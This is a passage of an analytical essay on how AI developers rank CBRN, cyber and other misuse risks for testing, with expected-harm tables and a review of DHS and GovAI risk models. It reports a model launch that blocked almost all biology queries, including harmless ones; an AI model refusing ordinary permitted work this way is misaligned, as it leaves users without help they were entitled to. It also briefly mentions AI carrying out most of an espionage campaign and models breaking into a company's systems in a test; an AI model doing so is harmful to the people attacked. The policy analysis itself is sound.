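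A nuclear attack would clearly be severe, so the argument for testing biology first is based on the materials each kind of weapon requires. Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who observed about 25 years ago that building a nuclear weapon took rare raw materials as well as protected information. Joy expected newer technologies, including genetics, to need neither rare materials nor large facilities. Developers therefore learn less about whether an attack has become feasible from testing a model's nuclear knowledge than from testing its biological knowledge. Meta appears to have made a similar choice, since its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* covers chemical and biological risks but does not list radiological or nuclear ones.

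The argument from materials applies better to nuclear weapons than to radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A stronger reason to rank radiological weapons below biological ones is probably that their effects stay local. In its 2025 essay, Anthropic makes the same distinction between a virus, which can spread far beyond its first target, and weapons with more local effects.

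### Ranking within biology

Biological harms range from a laboratory accident that infects one worker to a pandemic, and testing a model for all of them would be a huge task. In the published version of *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu and colleagues advise developers to rank harms by the scale of their consequences and to test first for abilities that could help cause a pandemic in people, or a similar event in animals, plants or the environment. A biological agent that does not spread between victims can still harm large groups, but the harm is self-limiting.

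Prioritizing pandemic risks departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which focuses more on common, less serious accidents. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge the difference and think the scale of a pandemic justifies it. They add that US policy on dangerous research already applies its highest level of oversight to work on potential pandemic pathogens.

They also recommend testing for capabilities rather than against a list of named pathogens, because lists adapt poorly to new technology and can give a false sense of security. In 2024, Pannu and colleagues criticised the question of whether an AI tool helps with "bioweapons planning" as ambiguous and too narrow. They wanted to know whether a model makes large-scale harm more likely, whether deliberate or accidental. Anthropic's two-day trial measured planning, so it covered only part of what they wanted to know.

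Developers could also miss a dangerous ability by testing each tool separately. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological tools may have abilities not apparent in either alone. Pannu and colleagues had earlier found that none of the small studies done by then looked at such combinations.

A narrow priority can also make safeguards narrower. Pannu and colleagues want developers to use "a scalpel rather than an ax", so that most biological research can continue unhindered. Anthropic instead blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. This was a deliberate precaution, but it also blocked many harmless questions.

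Pannu and colleagues compare biological risks only with each other, so their advice supports testing biology before cyber only if severity should also decide the order between domains.

### Which premises are specific to biology

Some of the premises would support testing other domains just as well.

| Premise | What it is mainly about | Where else it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack could be among the worst catastrophes on record | Biology | Nuclear weapons |
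| Skill holds attackers back more than materials do | Biology | Sophisticated cyberattacks and, in part, chemical weapons |
| A model can supply the skill | AI | Any domain that depends on skill |
| Defences are slow or weak | Biology | Chemical weapons, in Anthropic's view |
| There may be little warning | Rare events in general | Any domain with few precedents |

The Frontier Model Forum uses several of these premises without singling out biology. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of the risks for which safety frameworks are most useful, which largely match OpenAI's checklist but omit the requirement that a risk be measurable. The Forum finds growing agreement that CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI belong in these frameworks. Its criteria justify including biology but not ranking it first.

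On CSIS's account, models add at least as much skill in cyber as in biology, so the premise about AI isn't a reason to test biology first either.

Biology comes before nuclear weapons because those depend on materials that a model cannot supply, and before chemical weapons because those are harder to scale up. Amodei ranks cyberattacks lower because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. This is a reasonable way to rank them, but the order could change if one of those facts changed. For instance, if AI made mass-casualty cyberattacks feasible, much of the case for ranking cyber lower would disappear. Amodei accepts that a more dangerous route than biology may emerge.

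He also ranks biology first only among the ways individuals and small groups could use AI to cause destruction. He thinks people should probably worry "substantially more" about governments and other powerful organisations using AI to seize or hold power, a risk that developers' lists of misuse domains mostly leave out.

### How much depends on the worst case

The case for testing biology first depends strongly on pandemics. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a biological attack either fails to spread and kills ten people, or starts a pandemic that kills ten million, roughly the toll of COVID-19. The expected deaths per attack then depend on the chance of a pandemic.

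| Chance that an attack starts a pandemic | Expected deaths from a pandemic | Expected deaths otherwise | Share from a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Pandemics account for nearly all the expected harm from biological attacks, even if only one attack in 100,000 causes one. Someone who is very unsure of the odds can therefore still be confident that pandemics deserve the most attention within biology. The comparison with other domains is much less certain. The expected toll falls from about 100,000 deaths per attack in the first row to 110 in the second, and a drop that large could easily move biology from above another domain to below it.

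If biological weapons could not cause a pandemic, they would look much like chemical weapons. They could kill many people in one place, but an attacker would have to repeat the attack to reach a catastrophic death toll. Anthropic's reason for ranking chemical weapons lower would then apply to biological weapons too.

Anthropic thinks each step towards the use of a novel weapon is plausible but the whole sequence is "highly unlikely". It still makes the threat a priority because of the potential damage. Amodei discusses a more extreme risk, a kind of engineered organism, not yet created, that could at worst destroy all life on earth. He grants that such risks are obscure and might seem unlikely, but thinks the stakes are high enough to take them seriously.

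Taken alone, that reasoning would favour whichever scenario someone could make sound worst. Anthropic limits this risk by checking its scenarios against history, and the Frontier Model Forum does so by asking for a credible path to harm and warning against becoming "overly speculative". But neither gives a probability below which a developer may ignore a scenario, so two careful developers could apply the same rule and set very different cutoffs.

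A lower bar for catastrophe would make the worst case less important. The Forum puts large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, under which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. A large cyberattack could meet either threshold, as well as the one in SB 53. Biology might still have the higher expected harm, but a developer would need to estimate the probabilities to show it.

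In its 2025 essay, Anthropic places biological risk from AI firmly among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". It says its own staff debate how large the risk is and how well they can estimate it.

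## The case for putting cyber first or spreading the effort

Critics of a biology-first order disagree about what should replace it. Some would put cyberattacks first. Some think AI developers exaggerate the biological risk, regardless of which domain should come first. Others want developers to spread their testing over more kinds of harm, including nuclear weapons, manipulation and discrimination.

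### Why cyber might come first

People who want to make a biological weapon still need a laboratory, materials and weeks of physical work, even with a model's help. A cyberattack needs none of these, and a model with access to a computer can carry out much of it without human help. CSIS thinks cyber threats are arriving sooner than others partly for this reason and partly because training favours coding. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months.

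Motive is also less of an obstacle than in biology, because many people already attack computers for money or for a government. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. If a model makes such people more capable, they will probably use the help at once. Because attacks are frequent, developers can also compare their test results with real attacks, which they cannot do for pandemics.

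The US government seems to have moved towards putting cyber first. On the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2026), Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations described a meeting at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the heads of large Wall Street banks discussed Claude Mythos. He said the government has since felt compelled to assess new models primarily for their cyber capabilities, including their capacity to disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. He called novel biological and chemical weapons the most significant of the other concerns. At a Milken Institute (2026) event in May, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the question about Mythos was how to use it to harden government systems and protect critical private-sector systems.

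Kratsios's remark points to the main reply, which is that people can repair software. Once someone finds a flaw, the maker can fix it for every user, and a model that finds flaws for attackers can find them for defenders too. In a competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

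Defenders may not use these tools quickly enough, though. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable of about fifty experts. One expected AI to let defenders close vulnerabilities at a speed attackers could not match. But participants also described security staff with more alerts than they could handle, and companies that adopted new tools slowly because of cost and regulation. Several expected attackers to shift from exploiting flaws in code to tricking people with AI-written phishing messages and impersonation, which software patches cannot fix.

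The participants also thought that attackers' use of AI had been incremental so far because older methods still made money. That judgement was out of date within four months, when Anthropic reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Even if defenders gain the advantage in the long run, they could suffer badly before they catch up.

Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden who now advises Anthropic, questions whether cyber is a separate problem. In a CBS News interview that AlterNet reported, he said he sees current models as "generally capable models" that can do expert tasks in biology as well as cyber. If he is right, a jump in a model's cyber skills is also a reason to retest its biology skills.

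### Whether a cyberattack could match a pandemic

The costliest cyberattacks on record have done far less damage than COVID-19. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, estimates that the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, and describes them as plausibly the most expensive ever. By the IMF's later figure of $13.8 trillion, COVID-19 cost about 1,400 times as much as NotPetya. John Halstead, a research fellow at GovAI, said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that the base rate of damage from cyberattacks does not seem very large.

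GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any comparable one on record. That damage would still be less than 1% of the cost of COVID-19. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck to such an attack, so testing one technical skill would not show whether it had become feasible. GovAI's work on worms adds that few published models explain how AI's cyber skills would lead to harm.

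Other people expect cyberattacks much worse than those on record. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that an attack unprecedented in scale was certain and only its date was unknown. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, said AI tools would be powerful enough to "paralyze a country". Other former officials thought a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) makes a similar case about autonomous military software. A survey of 93 cybersecurity experts by the analytics firm CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re suggests that a catastrophic global malware attack is possible, according to ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*.

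These warnings are so vague that they are hard to compare with a pandemic. An attack on an unprecedented scale could be one that costs $20 billion. Some analysts who spoke to ABC News for *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) doubted that AI would carry out a society-wide attack, partly because such warnings are usually vague and hypothetical. The officials and experts make a reasonable case that a cyberattack could be far more costly than any so far, but the case that one could kill millions of people is much weaker.

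Cyber could still cause as much expected harm as biology because attacks are frequent. For example, if AI raised the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by 1 in 1,000, and such a pandemic costs $13.8 trillion, the expected economic loss would be $13.8 billion a year. AI would do about the same economic damage by causing one or two more attacks like NotPetya each year.

If the comparison includes deaths, ten million of them add about $83 trillion to the cost of the pandemic, at Righetti's rate of a little over $8 million per death. The expected loss then rises to about $97 billion a year, and AI would have to cause nearly ten such cyberattacks a year to match it. Someone who puts cyber first therefore has to believe either that AI will make very costly attacks routine or that it adds very little to the chance of a pandemic, but doesn't have to believe that a cyberattack could be as bad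 as a pandemic.

### The view that biological risk is overstated

Terrorists have seldom used biological weapons, and the attacks on record have caused few casualties. The deadliest attack in the United States, in 2001, killed five people. Sceptics think this record should count for more than it does, because groups that wanted to kill large numbers of people have had decades to try.

Kratsios takes a version of this view. In an August 2026 interview, he named cyber and biology as the two main risks from AI but called the alarm about biology overblown so far, according to two online summaries, MindStudio's *The White House's Real AI Fears* and Summify's *Michael Kratsios*. He said people had been warning about AI and biological weapons since about 2021 or 2022 and nothing had happened, but he still wanted the government to build the capacity to test for the risk.

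Most of those years are weak evidence, because the models of 2021 and 2022 could give an attacker little help. Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025. So when Kratsios spoke, there had been little more than a year in which an attack might have been expected, and the most capable models had safeguards for much of that time.

The sceptics' better argument rests on why past bioweapons programmes failed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, makes it in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes. She found that money, materials and written instructions were not enough. Much of the necessary skill was tacit, and it belonged to teams who had worked together for years in one place. When scientists moved or a programme started at a new site, the work often stalled.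 Secrecy and bad management made this worse by keeping people from sharing what they knew. In the 1990s, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists failed to produce an effective biological weapon.

On this account, a model that supplied every relevant document would still not provide most of what a weapons programme needs. The 153-person laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no significant help, fits that view. So does a more recent experiment that CSIS describes, because its remarkable results came from experts with specially adapted models and a well-equipped laboratory. They used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and got 16 that worked.

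Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote before people could ask a model for help when an experiment failed. It is unclear how far models can replace an experienced colleague, and the laboratory trial tested only models from mid-2025. A model might also weaken the organisational barrier by doing the work of several specialists, so that fewer people would have to cooperate in secret. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that the AI tools that speed up drug discovery can also reduce the expertise, time and money needed to make biological weapons.

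Published research doesn't settle how much language models increase biological risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites one review that found no support for the idea that public language models significantly increase this risk, and another that found recent models could give significant guidance to motivated people. The models changed between the two reviews, which may explain some of the difference. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* adds that specialists keep key evidence about malicious actors and their technical difficulties confidential, and that rules often prohibit realistic tests. Developers therefore cannot publish all the evidence that worries them for sceptics to inspect.

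The other reply to the sceptics is that a short record of rare events is weak evidence about the worst case, even if nothing about the world changes. Suppose that 199 biological attacks in 200 kill five people and the other one kills a million. The true average is about 5,000 deaths per attack. But a record of 40 attacks has an 82% chance (0.995^40) of containing no catastrophe. Anyone who averaged such a record would get five deaths per attack, which is too low by a factor of about 1,000, and couldn't detect the error from the record alone.

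AI could also change the pattern, and the record would then describe conditions that no longer exist. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make this point in *Beyond the Binary* about models that anyone can download, writing that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". Taken literally, that is too strong, because each year without an attack should lower our estimate of the risk. But when models are improving this fast, a few such years should lower it only slightly.

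The objection that developers make to sceptics about biology also applies to people who dismiss cyber risk because past losses are modest. The American Academy of Actuaries argues that historical data are not enough to predict extreme cyber losses, because so many organisations share the same technology that one flaw could affect millions of users at once. Halstead's point about base rates is open to the same objection, but it is somewhat stronger than the sceptics' argument about biology, because thousands of smaller cyberattacks give at least some idea of how quickly larger ones become rarer.

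Many of the people who build the models worry about biological weapons despite the record. In *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Axios reported that almost all the AI leaders it asked said privately that an engineered pathogen worried them most. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter warning of biological weapons made with AI. These leaders know more than outsiders about what their models can do, but not necessarily about how weapons programmes fail. Axios also asked what they feared most, and people can reasonably fear an event most even if they think it unlikely.

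### Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and manipulation

Anthropic leaves out nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to get, which is a good argument about terrorists but a weaker one about states. In a 2025 paper that CSIS summarises, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI may lower technical and tacit-knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear infrastructure. Such a state may have solved part of the materials problem, so a lack of knowledge would be a larger share of the remaining obstacles. AI could also make some nuclear activities less visible and a secret programme harder to detect.

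Anthropic's earlier threshold for help to state weapons programmes covered this possibility, but there are reasons not to restore it. Few states are in this position, and those that are have their own specialists. They could also run a downloadable model that no developer can monitor. CSIS notes that inspectors benefit from AI too, since the International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring its use on satellite images and safeguards data. However, Anthropic gives a different reason, about materials, which does not address Allison and Herzog's argument.

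Chemical weapons need less separate justification as a testing priority, because developers usually group them with biological ones. CSIS reports that by 2025 leading models had outperformed experts on various tests in both biology and chemistry. A chemical weapon would do less harm than a pandemic, but estimating that harm does not involve the very uncertain chance that a disease will spread. Including chemistry also takes relatively little extra effort if the same outside specialists and safeguards can cover both.

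Unlike in the nuclear case, a model can supply the material for manipulation itself. It can write propaganda in any quantity, and Bengio and colleagues found that people already use AI this way. CSIS thinks the bottleneck is the audience. Someone who wants political influence needs readers who trust them and a platform that carries the message, and a model provides neither. A sudden catastrophe is therefore unlikely, but slow damage is still possible. Participants in the July 2025 roundtable expected disinformation to grow along with impersonation and phishing, so a developer that tests how well a model deceives people would also learn something about cyber risk.

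### Harms that the lists leave out

In 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, two US non-profits, raised a more basic objection to the scope of the first draft of NIST's guide to misuse. The draft covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, deception and sexual imagery but excluded bias, discrimination and false output. The non-profits argued that people can deliberately use a model to discriminate or mislead, and that leaving these harms out encourages developers to care less about them. They thought such harms were probably at least as common as those the draft covered.

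The two organisations also argue that developers cannot separate the listed harms from the excluded ones. They cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online are non-consensual intimate depictions, which mostly target women and LGBTQ+ people. Some automated filters wrongly remove ordinary pictures of LGBTQ+ people, and a filter that did this would add to the harm it was meant to reduce. They want developers to consult social scientists, public health experts and the people most likely to be targeted, as well as technical specialists.

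This objection is persuasive for sexual imagery and fraud, where knowing who gets hurt helps a developer choose the right safeguard. It is less persuasive for pandemics, because bias has little to do with whether a model can help someone start one, although epidemiologists would be useful. The stronger part of the objection is about how developers count harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both look for single events of enormous size, so a harm that reaches millions of people one at a time will never qualify, even if it does more total harm than an unlikely catastrophe would.

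A survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland gives some support for spreading the effort. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI between 2025 and 2030. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If danger is spread that widely, a developer that concentrates on two or three risks will miss most of it.

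However, these numbers are hard to accept as stated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85% (1 minus 0.9 to the eighteenth power). The total would be lower only if the risks overlapped a good deal, and then there would be fewer than 18 separate dangers to test for.

### Anthropic's argument for depth

Anthropic responds that studying a few risks closely produces better safeguards than analyzing many thinly. Its short list applies only to its scaling policy and risk reports, and other teams at the company work on child safety, political bias, self-harm and the effects of AI on jobs. Anthropic can therefore say that it hasn't ignored the harms that concern the two non-profits, but it has made fewer public commitments about them, which is part of what the non-profits object to.

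Anthropic also expects some of its work on priority risks to help with others, which is most plausible for safeguards. Measures that stop people from stealing a model protect against every kind of misuse. Anthropic plans to address novel weapons by extending its protections for known weapons to a wider set of uses. Fable 5 has the same kind of safeguard for biology and cybersecurity.

Tests carry over between domains much less than safeguards do. A trial in which novices plan laboratory work shows almost nothing about whether a model can break into a network or deceive a voter. A developer that tests only a few domains may build filters that would work in others without ever learning that it needs them there. The argument for depth therefore supports concentrating expensive trials and safeguards on a few risks, but it is a weak reason to skip cheap tests for the rest.

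### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as a catastrophe. The MIT and Queensland survey defined it as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which equates one death with $100,000. Righetti puts the dollar value of a death about 80 times higher. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion and a pandemic that kills a million people are both catastrophes under the survey's definition, but at Righetti's rate the pandemic is about 80 times worse, even before counting its economic cost.

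Two people could also agree on everything a model can do and still rank the domains differently because one worries about lone individuals and the other about governments. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is a stronger reason to doubt that an untrained person with a model could make a biological weapon than to doubt that a programme with a skilled team could. Allison and Herzog are concerned with states, while much of the case for putting cyber first depends on criminals who are already active.

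Views about AI's trajectory also shape which risks people prioritise, often implicitly, as the Federation of American Scientists (2026) observes in a briefing book for policymakers. Someone who expects progress to slow down has good reason to concentrate on cyberattacks and manipulation, which are already happening. Someone who expects models to keep improving quickly will not be much reassured by a laboratory trial of 2025 models, and may also expect cyber attackers' current advantage to disappear once defenders have the same tools.

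The hardest disagreement to resolve is over how much the absence of a mass-casualty biological attack shows about future risk. Sceptics take it as evidence that such an attack is very difficult. Anthropic and Amodei think AI could remove the difficulty, so they give the record less weight. The few past attacks are compatible with both views, and the choice between them can change the estimated probability of such an attack by a factor of 100 or more.

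## Whether the likelihood of an attack can be calculated

The record of mass-casualty attacks is too short for analysts to estimate the probability of one directly, but they can try to calculate it from the probabilities of the separate steps in an attack. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did this for biological weapons in 2006, and researchers at GovAI and SaferAI have since applied similar methods to AI. The debate over the DHS attempt is unusually well documented because the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed it at length and DHS published a reply.

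### How an event tree works

The standard tool is an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches wherever things could go more than one way. Each branch has a probability, which may depend on the branches before it. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each complete path, called a scenario, to get the scenario's probability. They then multiply that by the scenario's consequences and add up the results for all the scenarios.

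In this example, which uses invented numbers, a group that wants to attack can choose option A or option B.

| Step | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group attempts an attack this year | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it chooses this option | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that its preparations succeed | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that defenders fail to stop it | 50% | 25% |
| Probability of the whole path | 0.15% | 0.2% |
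| Deaths if the attack goes ahead | 10,000 | 500 |
| Expected deaths a year | 15 | 1 |

An attack with option B is more likely, but option A ranks first because its expected death toll is fifteen times as high. This ranking depends on every number in the column. If preparations for option A succeeded 3 times in 1,000 instead of 5 times in 100, its expected toll would be 0.9 deaths and option B would rank first.

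DHS took the method from nuclear safety, citing two reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in the 1990s. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the 2008 review, also cites the 1975 Rasmussen Report, which set out the theory. Many of the steps in a reactor accident are failures of parts such as pumps and valves. Engineers can test those parts and record how often they fail, so they can estimate the chance of an accident that nobody has ever seen. There is no similar test for how often a terrorist group will decide to attack.

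### The 2006 assessment

President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the biological threat in April 2004, and DHS completed the first in January 2006. It covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree with 17 stages, starting with how often terrorists would attempt an attack. Later stages covered the attackers' choices and the points at which the authorities might detect or interrupt the plan.

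DHS got the probabilities from specialists, most of whom worked for its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute. They gave a best estimate and a range for each probability. A computer drew values from those ranges, worked through the whole tree, and repeated the process 500 times for each agent. Separate models estimated how many people would die at the end of each path.

The trees that DHS reported had between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands or more, so the results came from multiplying very small probabilities by very large death tolls.

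The main product was a chart that ranked the 28 agents by expected deaths, with a range for each. DHS chose this format because the officials who would use the assessment had asked for groups of agents in order of risk. DHS normalized the results by dividing each agent's expected deaths by the total for all 28, so the chart did not show actual numbers of deaths. In the example above, option A would score 0.94 and option B 0.06.

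### The Council's two reviews

The National Research Council reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) assessment twice and was much more critical the second time. Its *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007), which relied on two days of briefings, found the work mostly consistent with accepted practice in reactor and chemical safety. The Council also asked DHS to state the purpose of the analysis, model intelligent adversaries better and connect the results more closely to decisions.

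A National Research Council committee read the full DHS report before completing its final review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee described "mathematical and statistical mistakes that have corrupted results" and models far more detailed than the data could support. The Council advised DHS not to base decisions on its assessment until it had corrected the faults, and not to extend the method to chemical or radioactive threats.

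In its response to a draft of the final review, DHS (2008) accepted many of the suggestions for improvement but rejected the advice to stop using the assessment. It also questioned why the Council had changed its mind, since its records showed that two leading committee members had received the full report in October 2006, months before the interim review appeared. This is a reasonable complaint about the process, but it doesn't show that the later criticisms are wrong.

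### The mathematical errors

The clearest error was in how DHS calculated the expected number of attacks by a group, which it multiplied by the consequences of an attack. Suppose a group has carried out one attack, and each further attempt succeeds with probability *p* until the authorities stop the group. The expected number of attacks is then 1/(1 − *p*). DHS's report used 1 + *p*/(1 + *p*)² instead, and a later briefing replaced this with 1 + *p*/(1 − *p*)², which is also wrong. If *p* is 0.9, the correct answer is 10 attacks, while the two formulas give 1.25 and 91.

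DHS admitted the mistake, which it called typographical, but said that it had no effect on the published results. An error cancels out when DHS divides by the total, but only if it multiplies every agent's risk by the same amount. This error may not have done so, because in the National Research Council's outline of the tree, the chance of repeated attacks depends on the first stage, which also indirectly influences the choice of agent. The cancellation is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it.

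The Council's more basic objection to this part of the tree was that the government would change its defences after one attack, making nearly all the other probabilities out of date. The Council recommended removing the stage. DHS's point about cancellation does not address this objection, but the objection matters less for a ranking than for an estimate of the total toll.

The evidence for the other alleged errors is weaker. According to DHS, the Council claimed in its draft that the probabilities of alternative outcomes might not add up to 1. DHS replied that it had split each choice into a series of two-way choices, which guarantees the right total. In its final review, the Council accepts that the totals come to 1 but still objects to how DHS arrived at the individual probabilities. The Council also doubted DHS's method for drawing random samples. DHS cited the published procedure it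 had followed and conceded only that another method might have given more precise results.

On the public evidence, the Council found one definite error but did not show that this error changed the ranking, so its claim that mistakes had corrupted the results looks too strong.

### More detail than the data supported

The Council thought that asking specialists for ranges was unnecessary because single estimates would give the same averages with much less work. If a specialist thinks the chance of some step is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the expected toll is the same as with a single estimate of 20%. For a chain of steps, this holds only if the errors in the different estimates are unrelated.

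DHS replied that the ranges showed leaders how uncertain the results were, and that without them leaders would have accepted a simple ranking as sound. The Council is right about the averages, but DHS has the better argument for anyone setting priorities. When two agents have different averages but their ranges overlap almost completely, their order means little.

The dispute about disease models is harder to settle. The Council said that DHS's model of how outbreaks spread needed data that did not exist. DHS replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model, one that DHS had proposed for the 2008 edition in a February 2007 presentation. The 2006 assessment used a model of that type only for the six contagious agents out of 28, and DHS took the inputs from more than 2,800 articles. DHS also found that some of the Council's wording closely matched an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard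 professor who had heard most of the presentation but had not read the assessment.

If DHS's account is right, the criticism does not apply to 22 of the agents, but it still applies to the six contagious ones, which matter most for the risk of a pandemic. In a passage DHS quotes, the Council describes how leading researchers modelled outbreaks of a disease with good historical records. They disagreed about whether various responses would be adequate, and took years to trace the disagreement to two assumptions: when patients become infectious and how fast the authorities act. A large number of articles does not remove uncertainty about assumptions like these.

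### What the ranking was good for

Normalizing the results hid the size of the risk. The Council imagined new defences that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, and found that the DHS results would not change. In the example above, the expected tolls would fall from 15 and 1 to 5 and 0.33, but the scores would still be 0.94 and 0.06.

DHS said that it had explained the calculation, that White House staff wanted relative risk, and that it could remove the normalization step at the "push of a button". This is a good defence if the list only has to rank agents against each other. The criticism still applies to any broader use, because a normalized score cannot show whether biological defence deserves more money than something else, or whether biological weapons are a greater danger than cyberattacks.

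The Council's complaint about decisions also still holds. Officials could not easily use the software to find out how much a new measure would reduce the risk, because they needed its creators to run it. DHS said that calculating the tree took only minutes and that the White House had set the scope of the work. But DHS had already accepted most of the interim review's recommendations, including the one about decisions, so it did not really defend the 2006 edition on this point.

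The Council also wanted DHS to count economic, agricultural and environmental losses. DHS agreed and said it had added them to the 2008 edition. It rightly doubted that leaving them out had made the estimates of deaths useless. The two sides disagreed most about whether fixed probabilities can describe attackers who adapt to defences. DHS said its analysts had already taken terrorists' aims into account.

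DHS also scored the agents by a simpler method, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That is some reassurance that the order did not depend on the complicated tree, but two methods can agree because they share the same mistaken assumptions. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

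### An official ranking across domains

The official effort that came closest to comparing whole domains began in 2007, when a second presidential directive called for an integrated risk assessment of all CBRN weapons. The Council reported that DHS was preparing the 2008 edition of its biological assessment in response.

An integrated ranking of the domains needs estimates of the actual toll in each one and a common measure of loss, which the Council recommended. If DHS normalized each domain's list separately, a score of 0.3 on one could represent more deaths than a score of 0.9 on another. The ranking also needs estimates of how often terrorists would attempt each kind of attack. The Council considered that stage of the biological tree a distraction and wanted to remove it. Without it, the tree gives the expected toll per attempt instead of per year, so a domain where attempts are rare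 could rank too high.

DHS classified the results of the 2006 assessment, and the Council complained that nobody could reproduce them or independently test their accuracy. As DHS pointed out, the secrecy also weakened the Council's own review, because the experts who peer-reviewed it could not read the classified report and had to rely on the Council's description of it. To check an integrated ranking, an outsider would also need the estimated rate of attempts in each domain, the specialists' probabilities, and the weights given to different kinds of loss. An AI developer could not responsibly adopt an official ranking without seeing these.

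The Council still judged the relative severity of attacks without a calculation that it trusted. It wrote that a pandemic started by terrorists could cause millions of casualties, far more than it would expect from nuclear terrorism or chemical attacks.

### GovAI's model of biological attacks

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early models of AI risk have to rely heavily on expert judgement because there are so few precedents. It adds that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement for reactors too. The recent models of AI misuse are much simpler than the DHS tree, and their creators have published the assumptions.

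Righetti multiplied six factors to estimate deaths from biological attacks by individuals or very small groups, and rated the evidence for each factor.

| Factor | Evidence | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People with the relevant education and enough money | High | Mostly measured, from education and wealth statistics |
| Share who could succeed in a laboratory | Low | Judged, though trials could help |
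| Share who could overcome practical obstacles, such as detection | Medium | Judged, though trials could help |
| Share who would try in a given year | Low | Judged |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | Low | Judged |
| Deaths if it does | High | Estimated from natural epidemics |

Righetti models the effect of AI using hypothetical test results. In the main case, one trial finds that an AI system enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a difficult laboratory task, and another finds that it helps them to produce satisfactory plans. Righetti estimates that the number of people with the necessary ability would then rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable graduates are less likely to try than people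 with biology doctorates.

Evidence like the 153-person laboratory trial could replace a judgement about laboratory success with a measurement. Much of the uncertainty would remain, because a developer can test whether people could succeed in the laboratory but not how many would attempt an attack. If 10% of science graduates could succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed, the model's expected toll would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If one graduate in a million attempted an attack each year and nothing else changed, it would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000.

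The uncertainty also grows as the chain gets longer. Among the specialists and forecasters who reviewed the model, the typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths.

Even the estimate of deaths per epidemic, for which Righetti rates the evidence as high, depends on rare, very deadly epidemics. Most of the methods Righetti compared gave an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When Righetti left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Natural epidemics may also be a poor guide to deliberate ones.

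### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

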